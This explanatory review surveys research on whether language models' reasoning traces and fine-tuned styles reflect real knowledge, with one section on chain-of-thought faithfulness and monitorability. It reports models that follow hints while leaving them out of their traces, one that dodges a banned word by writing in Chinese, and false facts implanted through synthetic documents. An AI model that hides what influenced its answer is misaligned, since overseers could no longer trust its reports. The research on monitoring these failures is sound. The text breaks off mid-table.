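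If the manatee problem asks only for the number of salivary glands, the model can stop after three steps. It sometimes goes on to calculate the organs per manatee and per marsh, but almost never the number of walruses. At 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps from 0.4 to 3.7 percent. In problems with many more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3 to 9.6 percent. Between 89 and 97 percent of the unnecessary quantities the model calculated were needed to answer the original question, although only 18 to 28 percent of the unnecessary quantities it could have calculated were.

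So the steps needed for the original question still influence the model. But even in the harder version of the test, about nine in ten correctly answered problems had no unnecessary steps. A model that always calculated every step toward the original answer would have included unnecessary ones in nearly all of them. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that brevity here is "a property of how the questions are posed", but their figures don't support a claim that strong.

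Ye and colleagues also have evidence that the new study doesn't affect. They used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. They froze the trained model, gave it a problem and its question, and used a probe to predict which quantities the answer would require. On ordinary problems with the question at the end, the probe was right for about 95 to 99.8 percent of quantities, before the model had written any of its solution. Other probes could predict which quantities depended on which, including quantities that the answer didn't require. The same method worked much less well on an untrained network, so the probes weren't simply learning the task themselves.

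The probes also help explain the unnecessary steps. When Ye and colleagues changed the question in their harder set of problems, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need. The necessity probe had wrongly marked about four in five of these as necessary, so Ye and colleagues describe the extra steps as planning errors. The probe was also less accurate overall on changed questions, at around 90 percent in the harder set.

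Both groups' results fit a model that determines what it needs before it starts writing, with a bias towards the kind of question it saw in training. This is a reasonable case for planning, but a probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers would have to alter that information to confirm that the model uses it. The good evidence comes from inside the model. A reader who saw only the short traces could not have distinguished planning from a habit of moving towards the end of the chain.

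### Mazes and logic

Researchers have found a similar gap between answers and traces outside word problems. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati co-wrote both this study and the manatee one, so the two are not fully independent.

Each training maze came with a log from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. The log records each cell the algorithm adds to its list of candidates and each cell it finishes processing. A program can replay a model's log and catch mistakes such as exploring a wall or jumping to a cell that isn't adjacent.

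A model trained on one type of maze found a correct path in 79.9 percent of new mazes of that type, and 97.7 percent of those paths had valid traces. In a separate test, validity dropped with longer searches, as it had in the word problems, from 87.9 percent of correct paths within the training range to 51.8 percent in the longest searches.

Swapped traces had a very different effect in the mazes. A model trained without traces solved 10.0 percent of them. Training on correct traces raised this to 79.9 percent, and training on traces from unrelated mazes raised it to 83.3 percent. The gap was much larger on some unfamiliar mazes. In one case, the model trained on swapped traces produced correct paths 95.4 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for the model trained on correct traces. The models evidently benefited from writing long search-like text, even though it described the wrong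 maze.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but the same grid, while longer word problems require a longer sequence of calculations, each depending on the last. The content of the trace may matter more when the model can't do the whole sequence without writing it down. This explanation is plausible, so neither set of swapped-trace results should be generalized to all traces.

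Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their models further by rewarding correct paths and ignoring the content of the traces, much as developers do with reasoning models. In one case, the share of mazes solved rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of solved mazes with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. In another, accuracy also rose, but validity stayed at around 97 or 98 percent. Rewarding only answers evidently doesn't always damage the traces, but a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the damage in the first case.

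On familiar mazes, the length of the model's trace rose almost perfectly with the amount of searching that A* needed to do (rank correlation 0.98), but on an unfamiliar type of maze the two were almost uncorrelated (0.02). A long trace therefore may not show that a model is working hard on a difficult problem, as readers sometimes assume.

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), from a group at Harvard, examines when traces help. The group fine-tuned models to judge whether statements in propositional logic were true. Some models wrote a proof first and others answered directly. The test statements needed longer proofs than the training statements did.

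Writing a proof helped when the statements were varied and took relatively few steps to prove. On the most varied set, the largest model got 88.3 percent right with a proof and 78.6 percent without one. Proofs hurt accuracy when the statements were similar and took many steps. On a set based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole holds two or more), the model that answered directly got 83.4 percent right, compared with 36.6 percent for the model that wrote proofs. The proof-writing model ran out of space before reaching an answer about half the time. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, suggests that long traces also dilute the information the model needs.

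Tong and colleagues checked some of the proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. For each kind of statement, they took 100 examples from one model, so the figures are rough. When the model's verdict was right, its trace was also valid in 39.0 to 90.5 percent of cases, depending on the kind of statement. Every proof that Lean accepted led to the right verdict. As with the manatees, a valid derivation was much better evidence of a right answer than a right answer was of a valid derivation.

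### Did the written steps lead to the answer?

The checkers above can't show whether a trace is faithful, because a model could write a perfect derivation after reaching the answer some other way. Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding hints or making similar changes to the task, as in the tests of GPT-6 Astra.

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, some of them deliberately wrong. One type of hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and another told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint had influenced the model, the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged it in the trace. On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent.

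The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Anthropic also trained Claude to make more use of its traces on hard mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness improved at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one test and 20 percent on another.

In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. In one example, a medical question asked what increases the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long explanation of why fish was correct and never mentioned the hint. Someone judging the model's medical knowledge by this trace would see a confident argument for a false claim, with no sign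 that the claim came from a hint.

Newer models can acknowledge hints more often. *Lie to Me*, a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models, found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 percent of its traces but in none of its final answers. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale were 97.8 percent and 5.3 percent, so a reader would learn about the hint far more often from either model's trace than from its answer.

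These percentages also depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports overall faithfulness of 69.7 percent when scored by one AI judge and 82.6 percent when scored by another automated method. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the studies used different models and scoring methods.

A more basic objection is that the hint test checks only whether a trace mentions the hint. A trace could omit the hint and still accurately record much of the other reasoning that led to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test overstates how unfaithful traces are, though it still recommends caution. The test does establish that a trace can omit an important influence, but not that the rest of the trace is made up.

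In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined individual steps in the traces of nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they converted the model's internal activity into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as having committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 30 percent, then checked whether it had appeared in the trace yet.

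The two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps on average. In 58.0 percent of the mismatches, the model kept writing what looked like deliberation while its internal commitment barely changed. Replacing the text of such steps with unrelated text made almost no difference to the accuracy of the final answers. Agreement varied by task, from 91 percent for one model on a set of logic problems to 4 percent for another on a planning task.

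These later steps need not be deceptive, since a person who already knows an answer can still check it or write out a correct solution. The measure is also crude because it tracks only the probability of the correct answer, not whether the model has done the intermediate calculations. But the results do undermine the common view that a model reaches its answer as it writes the trace. Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where traces improved accuracy more, so a useful trace doesn't necessarily show when the model reached its answer.

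### When the model needs the trace

Anthropic acknowledged that the questions in its hint experiment weren't hard enough to require a trace. A model can follow the professor's suggestion without writing anything down, so it can easily leave the suggestion out of the trace. It would have a harder time leaving out a long calculation that it could do only by writing out the steps.

Puduppully and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others, which found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a written chain of thought. The iGSM results also show a need for written steps, since the model could solve short problems without a trace but failed at long ones.

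METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR treats the trace as a scratch pad that helps a model with memory and planning, and doubts that most safety analyses need every trace to be a complete account of the model's thinking. An evaluator looking for signs of cheating may need only one revealing line. Testing expertise in soil science requires more, but the evaluator could still learn a lot from a calculation the model needed to write down.

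The best systematic evidence on this side comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI used 13 evaluations to test monitors, which are models used to predict something about another model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint or cheated on a task. Monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

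In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these results, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe process evaluations, which are especially relevant to domain understanding. The testers choose problems with only a few valid routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor must identify which one the model took. Since the model must have used one of the listed routes, the testers can check the trace against that list, which is a firmer test than whether the trace seems plausible.

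OpenAI also found that it helped to ask a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. Reading the model's new reasoning trace gave a monitor more information than reading only its new answer.

Not all the results were good. Monitors did very poorly on one test of whether models' reasoning revealed sycophancy. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, but it said much larger runs could still cause one.

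Evidence on models from 2026 is more limited. OpenAI has since released data and code for its evaluations and published results for models up to GPT-5.4. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, monitors that could read traces also did better. This evidence supports reading traces to find out what a model did, but it doesn't directly support reading them to find out whether the model's facts and arguments about a subject are right. A monitor can correctly detect that a model used a hint, or a particular theorem, in a trace full of mistakes.

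### From small models to large ones

The manatee model is roughly the size of a small model from 2019 and was trained only on artificial word problems. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly from it to frontier systems is not justified. A large modern model would presumably make far fewer mistakes on a problem with 23 operations, and it might correct some of those it made.

Some differences could make the problem worse in large models, though. Puduppully and colleagues trained their main model entirely on valid traces in a fixed format, while developers often reward large models for right answers without checking the steps. Large models also write in ordinary language, so a reader has to work out what each step means before checking it.

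A few results come from larger or more realistic systems. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters on their maze traces and got largely similar results. Puduppully and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which people labelled errors in models' solutions to real school mathematics problems. Models rewarded only for final answers got about as many answers wrong as models rewarded for good steps, but more of their right answers came from wrong steps. These results make it unlikely that the gap occurs only in tiny models or artificial tasks. They don't show how often it occurs when Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra answers soil questions, and nobody can calculate that from the 31.6 percent figure.

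An invalid trace is also weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. In one of the manatee model's traces, the correct step multiplied the number of woodpeckers by the number of organs per woodpecker, which came to 0. The model wrote the letter for a different quantity, worth 13, but then used the correct value, 0, in the calculation. The shuffled-trace model failed every validity check and still answered as accurately as a model trained on perfect traces.

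## Fine-tuning experiments that separate style from knowledge

The manatee models began with no knowledge, but the soil team's model had already trained on an enormous amount of text, probably including a good deal about soil. Fine-tuning could therefore change how well the model uses what it already knew, as well as its style and knowledge. Researchers have tried to separate these effects since 2023, and have generally found that a few hundred examples are enough to change how a model writes, while models need much more training to learn new facts and often fail to retain them.

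### Models that sounded like ChatGPT

After ChatGPT came out, several groups fine-tuned freely available models on its answers and announced that they had nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed their model reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitation models to see what this training achieves. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly conversations that users had posted online.

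In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers also gave the models tests with fixed answers, covering exam questions, general knowledge and programming. Training on the broad mix of conversations improved none of these scores and lowered some.

The style transferred almost perfectly. Before training, the base model produced a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training, it did so in 81 percent, close to the 83 percent agreement between two separate answers from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 99 percent after 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in the comparison, so more training could raise it very little.

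In one example, someone asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the researchers judged the imitation model's answer completely inaccurate.

Narrower training worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, then trained models only on those.

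| Training data | Score, 7-billion model | Score, 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The 6,000 examples probably contained few of the facts in the test, so the models may mostly have learned to put knowledge they already had into the right form. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge from its original training. The drop after broad training may also be partly a matter of form, because the test accepts only exact matches and the conversations taught the models to chat. The knowledge scores in this study, the best-known example of style without knowledge, therefore depend somewhat on style.

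### Why a style is easier to learn than a fact

A soil textbook has the same tone on every page but may state a given threshold only once. A model trained on the book therefore gets thousands of chances to learn the tone and very few to learn the threshold. Its pretraining also already included textbook prose, so fine-tuning only has to make it produce that prose more often.

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found a way to measure the two kinds of learning on the same scale. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. They assume that this probability splits roughly into three parts:

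p(document) = p(topic) × p(facts | topic) × p(style | topic)

Suppose two documents have the same topic and the same facts, but one is in style A and the other in style B. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the first two parts:

p(document A) / p(document B) = p(style A | topic) / p(style B | topic)

The same trick works for facts, with one document true, the other false, and everything else the same. Suppose the soil model originally finds a textbook sentence about gypsum twice as probable as a chatty version of it, and 8 times as probable as a version that says gypsum supplies potassium. After fine-tuning, the ratios are 200 and 10. The model has learned a lot about how soil texts sound and very little about gypsum. (These numbers are invented.)

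To get such pairs, Zhang and Wu had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, changing only the topic, the facts or the style. One casual rewrite of an abstract about a rare tumour opens with "So, there's this thing called myeloid sarcoma", and other abstracts were rewritten as rap. Human checkers found that about 95 percent of the rewrites followed the instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on up to a million abstracts and averaged the ratios over many pairs.

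After training on only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, the models had learned to prefer medical topics and academic prose at the start of a document. Their preference for true statements over false ones grew steadily but more slowly, and it accounted for a small part of the total change. Developers often judge progress by the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, but most of the fall in loss on PubMed came from topic and style. The soil team's loss could likewise fall while its model learned little about soil.

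Learning facts can also require adjusting more parameters than learning style. Low-rank fine-tuning, a popular way to save money, adjusts a small set of parameters instead of the whole model. Adjusting less than 0.1% of the parameters taught topic and style about as well as adjusting all of them, but it taught facts much less well when there was a lot of training data.

The shift towards academic prose was largely independent of topic. A model fine-tuned on soil science should therefore keep some of its textbook tone when it writes about contract law, even if it doesn't use soil vocabulary there.

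Zhang and Wu acknowledge that style and content overlap, since technical terms belong to both. A model that writes "cation exchange capacity" in the right place has learned some of the field's vocabulary and perhaps some of its knowledge. They also tested at most a million abstracts, and a much larger training run might give different results.

### What makes facts stick

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) begin *From Style to Facts* with two experiments that seem to confirm the usual view. In the first, they fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, using roughly 500 to 700 short exchanges for each tone. Another model then matched ten answers to the ten tones with 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with an average of 10 percent for random matching.

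In the second experiment, the model was trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport events that took place in 2024, after the cutoff of its original training data. One of the test questions asked for the heat index recorded in a Philippine town on a particular day. The fine-tuned models got 11 percent of such questions right.

But the experiments differ in more than whether they teach style or facts. A tone contains very little information, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained on exchanges much like the test, while the Wikipedia models were trained on articles and then tested with exam questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore varied these features separately. They trained nearly 700 models, gave each one six kinds of test, and kept only test questions that a model could reliably answer when its prompt included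 the fact.

| What varied | Options | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 | Accuracy fell as the number rose, even with proportionally more training data |
| Kind of information | Numbers, categories or emotions | Numbers were hardest, and emotions were at least as easy as categories |
| What the facts concerned | Real things, fictional things or a persona for the model to play | This made little difference |
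| Training format | Questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, articles or reasoning problems | Questions and answers did best on most tests, and articles did poorly |
| Test format | Direct, conversational or role-play questions, filling gaps in articles, finishing articles or reasoning problems | Accuracy was higher when the test resembled the training, and reasoning scores were low throughout |

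A match between training and test formats predicted success well, but not perfectly. Models trained on questions and answers filled gaps in Wikipedia-style articles better than models trained on such articles, while training on articles prepared models poorly for direct questions.

Errors with numbers are especially hard to catch by reading traces, because the models nearly always gave a number of about the right size. When one model had to recall how many people had donated to a campaign, it said 912 instead of 578. A reader who didn't know the answer would have no reason to doubt either figure.

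Models still had difficulty with reasoning after training on examples of it. One example asks how many members of the Australian parliament a diplomat might aim to meet in four years. The sample answer counts the members, allows for scheduling, and cites an invented diplomat who met 107 of them. A model that had forgotten the number 107 could still write the rest of the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that models often failed to use a fact in multi-step reasoning even if they could state it when asked directly.

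They conclude that teaching a model facts isn't fundamentally different from teaching it a style. Tasks called knowledge injection tend to involve more information, more numbers, worse training formats and less familiar tests. The soil team's project has all four problems. The team gave its model textbooks and reports full of thresholds, and it wants advice that combines several facts. Turning the textbooks into questions and answers would probably have helped.

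These experiments used an older model and small training sets of about 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues expect much longer training to produce different trends, so the 11 percent can't be used to predict what a large company could achieve by training a model on a library of soil science.

### Reasoning habits as a style

Reasoning habits are part of a model's style, but they can also change its answers. A habit of rechecking its division might make a model better at soil science, although a sarcastic tone won't.

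Models easily learn the words that signal these habits. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces reasoning models' use of "wait" mostly to their training text, and finds that reinforcement learning alone rarely produces it. After fine-tuning on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait", a small mathematics model wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. Later reinforcement learning removed it. An NVIDIA model started sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that each model inherits its own mannerisms.

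Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which parts of a trace a model benefits from copying. They took 4,618 mathematics traces in which one reasoning model had reached the right answer, damaged them in various ways, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version. The scores below are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

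| Traces used in training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Reasoning words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

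(The study prints 56.7 for the untrained model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.)

Training on traces that ended in wrong answers worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. Three problems on the AIME, a 30-problem American competition, account for most of the 3.2-point gap. Putting the steps in the wrong order removed most of the benefit, and using steps from other problems made the model perform worse than it had before training, much as swapped traces failed to help in the manatee experiments. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its individual steps hardly does.

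That conclusion goes too far, because the model's performance collapsed when every digit in the training traces was random. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain many correct steps. The Qwen model already knew a lot of mathematics before this training, scoring 84.8 percent on one of the four tests, so it could ignore bad arithmetic in the traces. A model that had to learn the chemistry of gypsum from damaged traces would have no earlier knowledge of the subject to rely on.

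The models trained on shuffled traces used phrases from careful reasoning where they served no purpose. More than 92 percent of their responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. They also referred to calculations they had never made. Models trained on steps from other problems announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". A reader skimming either set of responses would find many apparent signs of careful thought.

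In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) identified the patterns of wording and structure in successful reasoning traces and built artificial traces that reproduced them. Models trained on the artificial traces did about as well as models trained on real ones, and performance improved even when the researchers altered the artificial traces to reach wrong answers. They take this as evidence that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns.

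*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training a student model on a more capable model's traces, all ending in wrong answers, could improve it more than training on correct solutions written by people. The paper suggests that this is because the model-written traces are closer to the way the student already writes, and because many contain useful steps despite the wrong answer.

These experiments leave open how much the student models understand, because either imitation or understanding could raise scores on familiar questions. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues examine small models that improve on mathematics tests after fine-tuning but do poorly when the questions are altered. They argue that imitation of the format overshadows genuine understanding.

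### When a borrowed style raises real performance

A copied style can improve a model's performance. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on DeepSeek R1's responses to 920 old AIME problems, including the roughly 15 percent that R1 got wrong. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.8 to 61.2 percent. A similar model trained with reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems scored 50.6 percent.

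The gains extended beyond mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the score rose from 34.9 to 60.0 percent. Training on mathematics traces can't have added much knowledge of biology. More likely, it helped the model use knowledge it already had, or simply answer exam questions properly, since a base model has had no training as an assistant. Another model trained by reinforcement learning reached 57.7 percent on the same questions with a more formal, step-by-step style, so a model can reach a similar score without R1's chattier style.

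The distilled model wrote like R1, often using "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". To test whether these words affected performance, the researchers prevented the model from producing them. Its AIME score fell from 61.2 to 50.3 percent, while its score on easier mathematics problems fell only from 93.8 to 91.7 percent. The model also got around the ban, sometimes by expressing doubt in Chinese.

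Banning the words also forces the model to write in a way it didn't practise, which could explain part of the drop. In the Qwen experiments, removing such words from the training traces did less damage, lowering the average by 3.3 points. In both cases, the model kept most of its ability without them. The useful part seems to be the habit of trying another approach, which the words help trigger.

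Learning a reasoning style can also improve a model's answers while weakening the link between the length of its traces and the difficulty of the problem. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared R1 and six smaller models distilled from its traces with people working on arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems. People take longer over hard problems, and the average correlation between their time and trace length was 0.64 for R1. For the distilled models it was only 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation.

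The title's first phrase comes from a Chinese story about someone who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgets their own. Hu, Peng and colleagues think the students did much the same. They argue that distillation lengthened the traces by a constant factor of about 2.44, whatever the problem's difficulty. But a constant factor can't explain the weaker correlation, because they calculated it from the logarithm of trace length, and multiplying every length by the same number would leave the correlation unchanged. Distillation must also have changed which problems got the longer traces.

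Meanwhile, the students' average accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.0 percent, with a rise from 83.9 to 96.4 percent on syllogisms and almost no change on common-sense problems. The students gave more correct answers even though their effort matched human effort less closely. A long trace from a distilled model is therefore weak evidence of how hard the problem was, but the reasoning is not useless.

### When a borrowed style hides ability

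In experiments from 2026, researchers trained models on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests, then tested them on mathematics. Some of these models got much worse at mathematics but mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice questions that needed only a one-token answer. The damage appeared when a model had to write out a long chain of reasoning.

Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger than the Qwen models, so a poor teacher doesn't fully explain the drop. The researchers tentatively suggest that the students had adopted a way of reasoning they weren't good at using. For example, Qwen models normally use a lot of formatting when they set out mathematics, but they stopped doing so after training on a small Llama model's chat replies.

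The researchers gave the students a small amount of further training on chat replies that the same models had written before the original training. This usually restored most of the lost performance, although none of it was aimed at mathematics. That suggests the original training had not destroyed the students' mathematical ability, since relearning it should have taken a lot of mathematics. Starting a student's answer with some of the original model's text also helped. Training on another model's lists of numbers, which carry very little reasoning style, did much less damage.

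Recovery wasn't always complete, and a large Llama model's output was still somewhat confused after the researchers had adjusted all its parameters. Still, quick recovery is good evidence that the knowledge was already in the student models, because brief training on old chat replies could hardly have taught them olympiad mathematics.

The soil team could make this mistake in reverse. Suppose its fine-tuned model learned about drainage but also picked up a way of writing from the textbooks that spoils its calculations. If the model then fails a set of hard drainage problems and writes clumsy traces, the team might wrongly decide that it never learned about drainage. A quick first check would be to ask it short, direct questions about the same facts. If it gets those right, the team should look at how it reasons before training it on more textbooks.

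### How deeply a model holds a fact

A correct reply to a direct question is still fairly weak evidence, because a model can repeat a sentence from its training without using it anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models, which makes it easier to tell what the training added, and developed tests of how far the models relied on those facts beyond repeating them.

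The study compared three methods for implanting a false fact in a model. The simplest was to put a persuasive instruction in the prompt. The second was to edit the model's parameters directly to change individual facts. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, was to train the model on ordinary web text along with 40,000 varied, generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true.

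One of the facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested three properties:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. They asked for a program to run a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget.
- *Robustness* is whether the fact survives a challenge. They told the model that it had just trained on something false and should rely on common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue with it over four turns.
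- *Internal representation* is whether the model's internal activity treats the fact like things it knows to be true. They measured this with probes, much as in the word-problem experiments.

Direct editing did badly throughout. A persuasive prompt did well on generality, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. A tester who had tried only the smart oven would have rated the prompt as highly as the documents. Facts taught through the documents mostly survived all the challenges, unless they were absurd. A model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the false law to solve physics problems, but then correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

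The probe results were more mixed. An ordinary probe classified most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter probe, trained to separate false implanted facts from true statements, identified most of the implanted facts and missed only the most plausible. This doesn't prove that the model represents the identified facts as false, because the probe may have detected quirks in the wording of the synthetic documents.

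More thinking didn't help the models detect their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues gave a reasoning model up to 1,200 tokens to examine what it had learned, and its answers hardly changed. In one trace about cakes, the model mentions that 350°F is common advice, compares it with 450°F and chooses 450°F, which would burn the cake. The trace still reads like an expert considering an objection.

This result also complicates the advice against training on articles. Zhao and colleagues allowed about 10,000 characters of text per fact, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for one fact and found that the variety of the documents was a large part of why the fact generalised. Documents can teach a model facts, but doing so may take far more documents than a soil team is likely to have.

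The tests would also work for true facts. Suppose the soil team's reports show that the clay on a certain river terrace swells much more than the published maps suggest. Without mentioning clay, the team could ask the model to plan a shed there, then challenge it with the maps. The team should also ask the original model the same questions. In the cake study, the unmodified model already agreed with many of the invented recent events because the real events had been surprising. Without that comparison, the researchers would have attributed that agreement to their training.

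A claim can be deeply embedded in a model and still be false, as the cake example shows. These tests measure whether a model has absorbed its training material, so someone who knows about soil has to check that the material is correct.

### What each kind of transfer predicts

The table below shows what the experiments suggest would happen if fine-tuning on soil texts taught a model only the field's style, only useful reasoning habits, or only knowledge of soil. Accuracy is relative to the same model before fine-tuning. Real training usually produces a mixture. The most direct way to separate the effects is to add a style control, a comparison model that learns to sound like the domain without learning its true content.

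The soil team's ten textbook questions all belong in the first row, where a good trace and a right answer are likely regardless of what the model learned. Questions in the second and third rows are better tests of knowledge. The last row helps separate knowledge from reasoning habits, because better habits should also help with difficult problems in other subjects.

| Prompt | Only the soil voice transferred | Useful reasoning habits transferred | Soil knowledge transferred |
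|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: a textbook question about sodium | Expert-sounding trace, often with a right answer from earlier knowledge or a memorised solution | Much the same, since an easy question leaves little room for improvement | Expert-sounding trace and a right answer |
| New in-domain: a wet season on a salty, sodic soil | Expert-sounding trace, no gain in accuracy, and wrong numbers of a plausible size | Better answers where the model already knew the facts | Better answers, with larger gains on direct questions than on multi-step ones |
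| Out-of-domain by format: the same problem in a farmer's rambling phone message | The voice may fade, with no gain in accuracy | Some gain if the problem is hard | Still a gain, though probably smaller than in the training format |
| Out-of-domain by subject: contract law | Some textbook tone without the soil terms, and accuracy unchanged or lower | Gains on hard problems here too | No gain, unless the case turns on a fact about soil |

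## How human readers and AI judges respond to fluent reasoning

A model that has learned only the style of soil science will mislead the soil team only if that style affects the people who read its traces. The best-known experiment on this question is more than fifty years old and used a human speaker.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor lecture on mathematical game theory and the education of doctors. They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on the application of mathematics to human behaviour. According to the statistics magazine *Significance*, the actor took phrases from a *Scientific American* article on game theory, stripped them of meaning, and added references to unrelated subjects. Knight, in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, adds that the script contained deliberate contradictions and logical errors.

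The audience of psychiatrists and psychologists asked many questions and liked the answers. All of them said afterwards that Dr. Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90 percent said that he had organised the material well. The researchers presented the lecture to three groups in all, and nobody recognised it as nonsense.

The audience was highly educated, but game theory wasn't their field, and a game theorist would presumably have objected within minutes. The experiment also had no sound lecture for comparison, so it can't show whether content affected the audience's ratings.

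In 1976, Williams and Ware varied both how much content a lecture contained and how expressively it was delivered. When the delivery was dull, students gave lower ratings to the lectures with the least content. Knight reports that when the delivery was expressive, students' ratings no longer reflected how much the lecture covered or how much they had learned.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new samples of students. They checked several other explanations for the high ratings, such as a habit of agreeing with questionnaires and respect for a supposed world authority. Every sample again rated the lecture highly. The students had enjoyed it, but when asked directly, they didn't believe they had learned much.

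So the original study is weaker evidence of deception than is commonly thought. It does show that praise for a performance is weak evidence about its content. The soil team may get very different answers if it asks readers whether a trace is impressive than if it asks whether they would now treat a field with gypsum.

### Readers who can't check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge whether an AI's answers were right. They showed high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects, but most of the problems were too hard for them. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

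The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments using only the problem and the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
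|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
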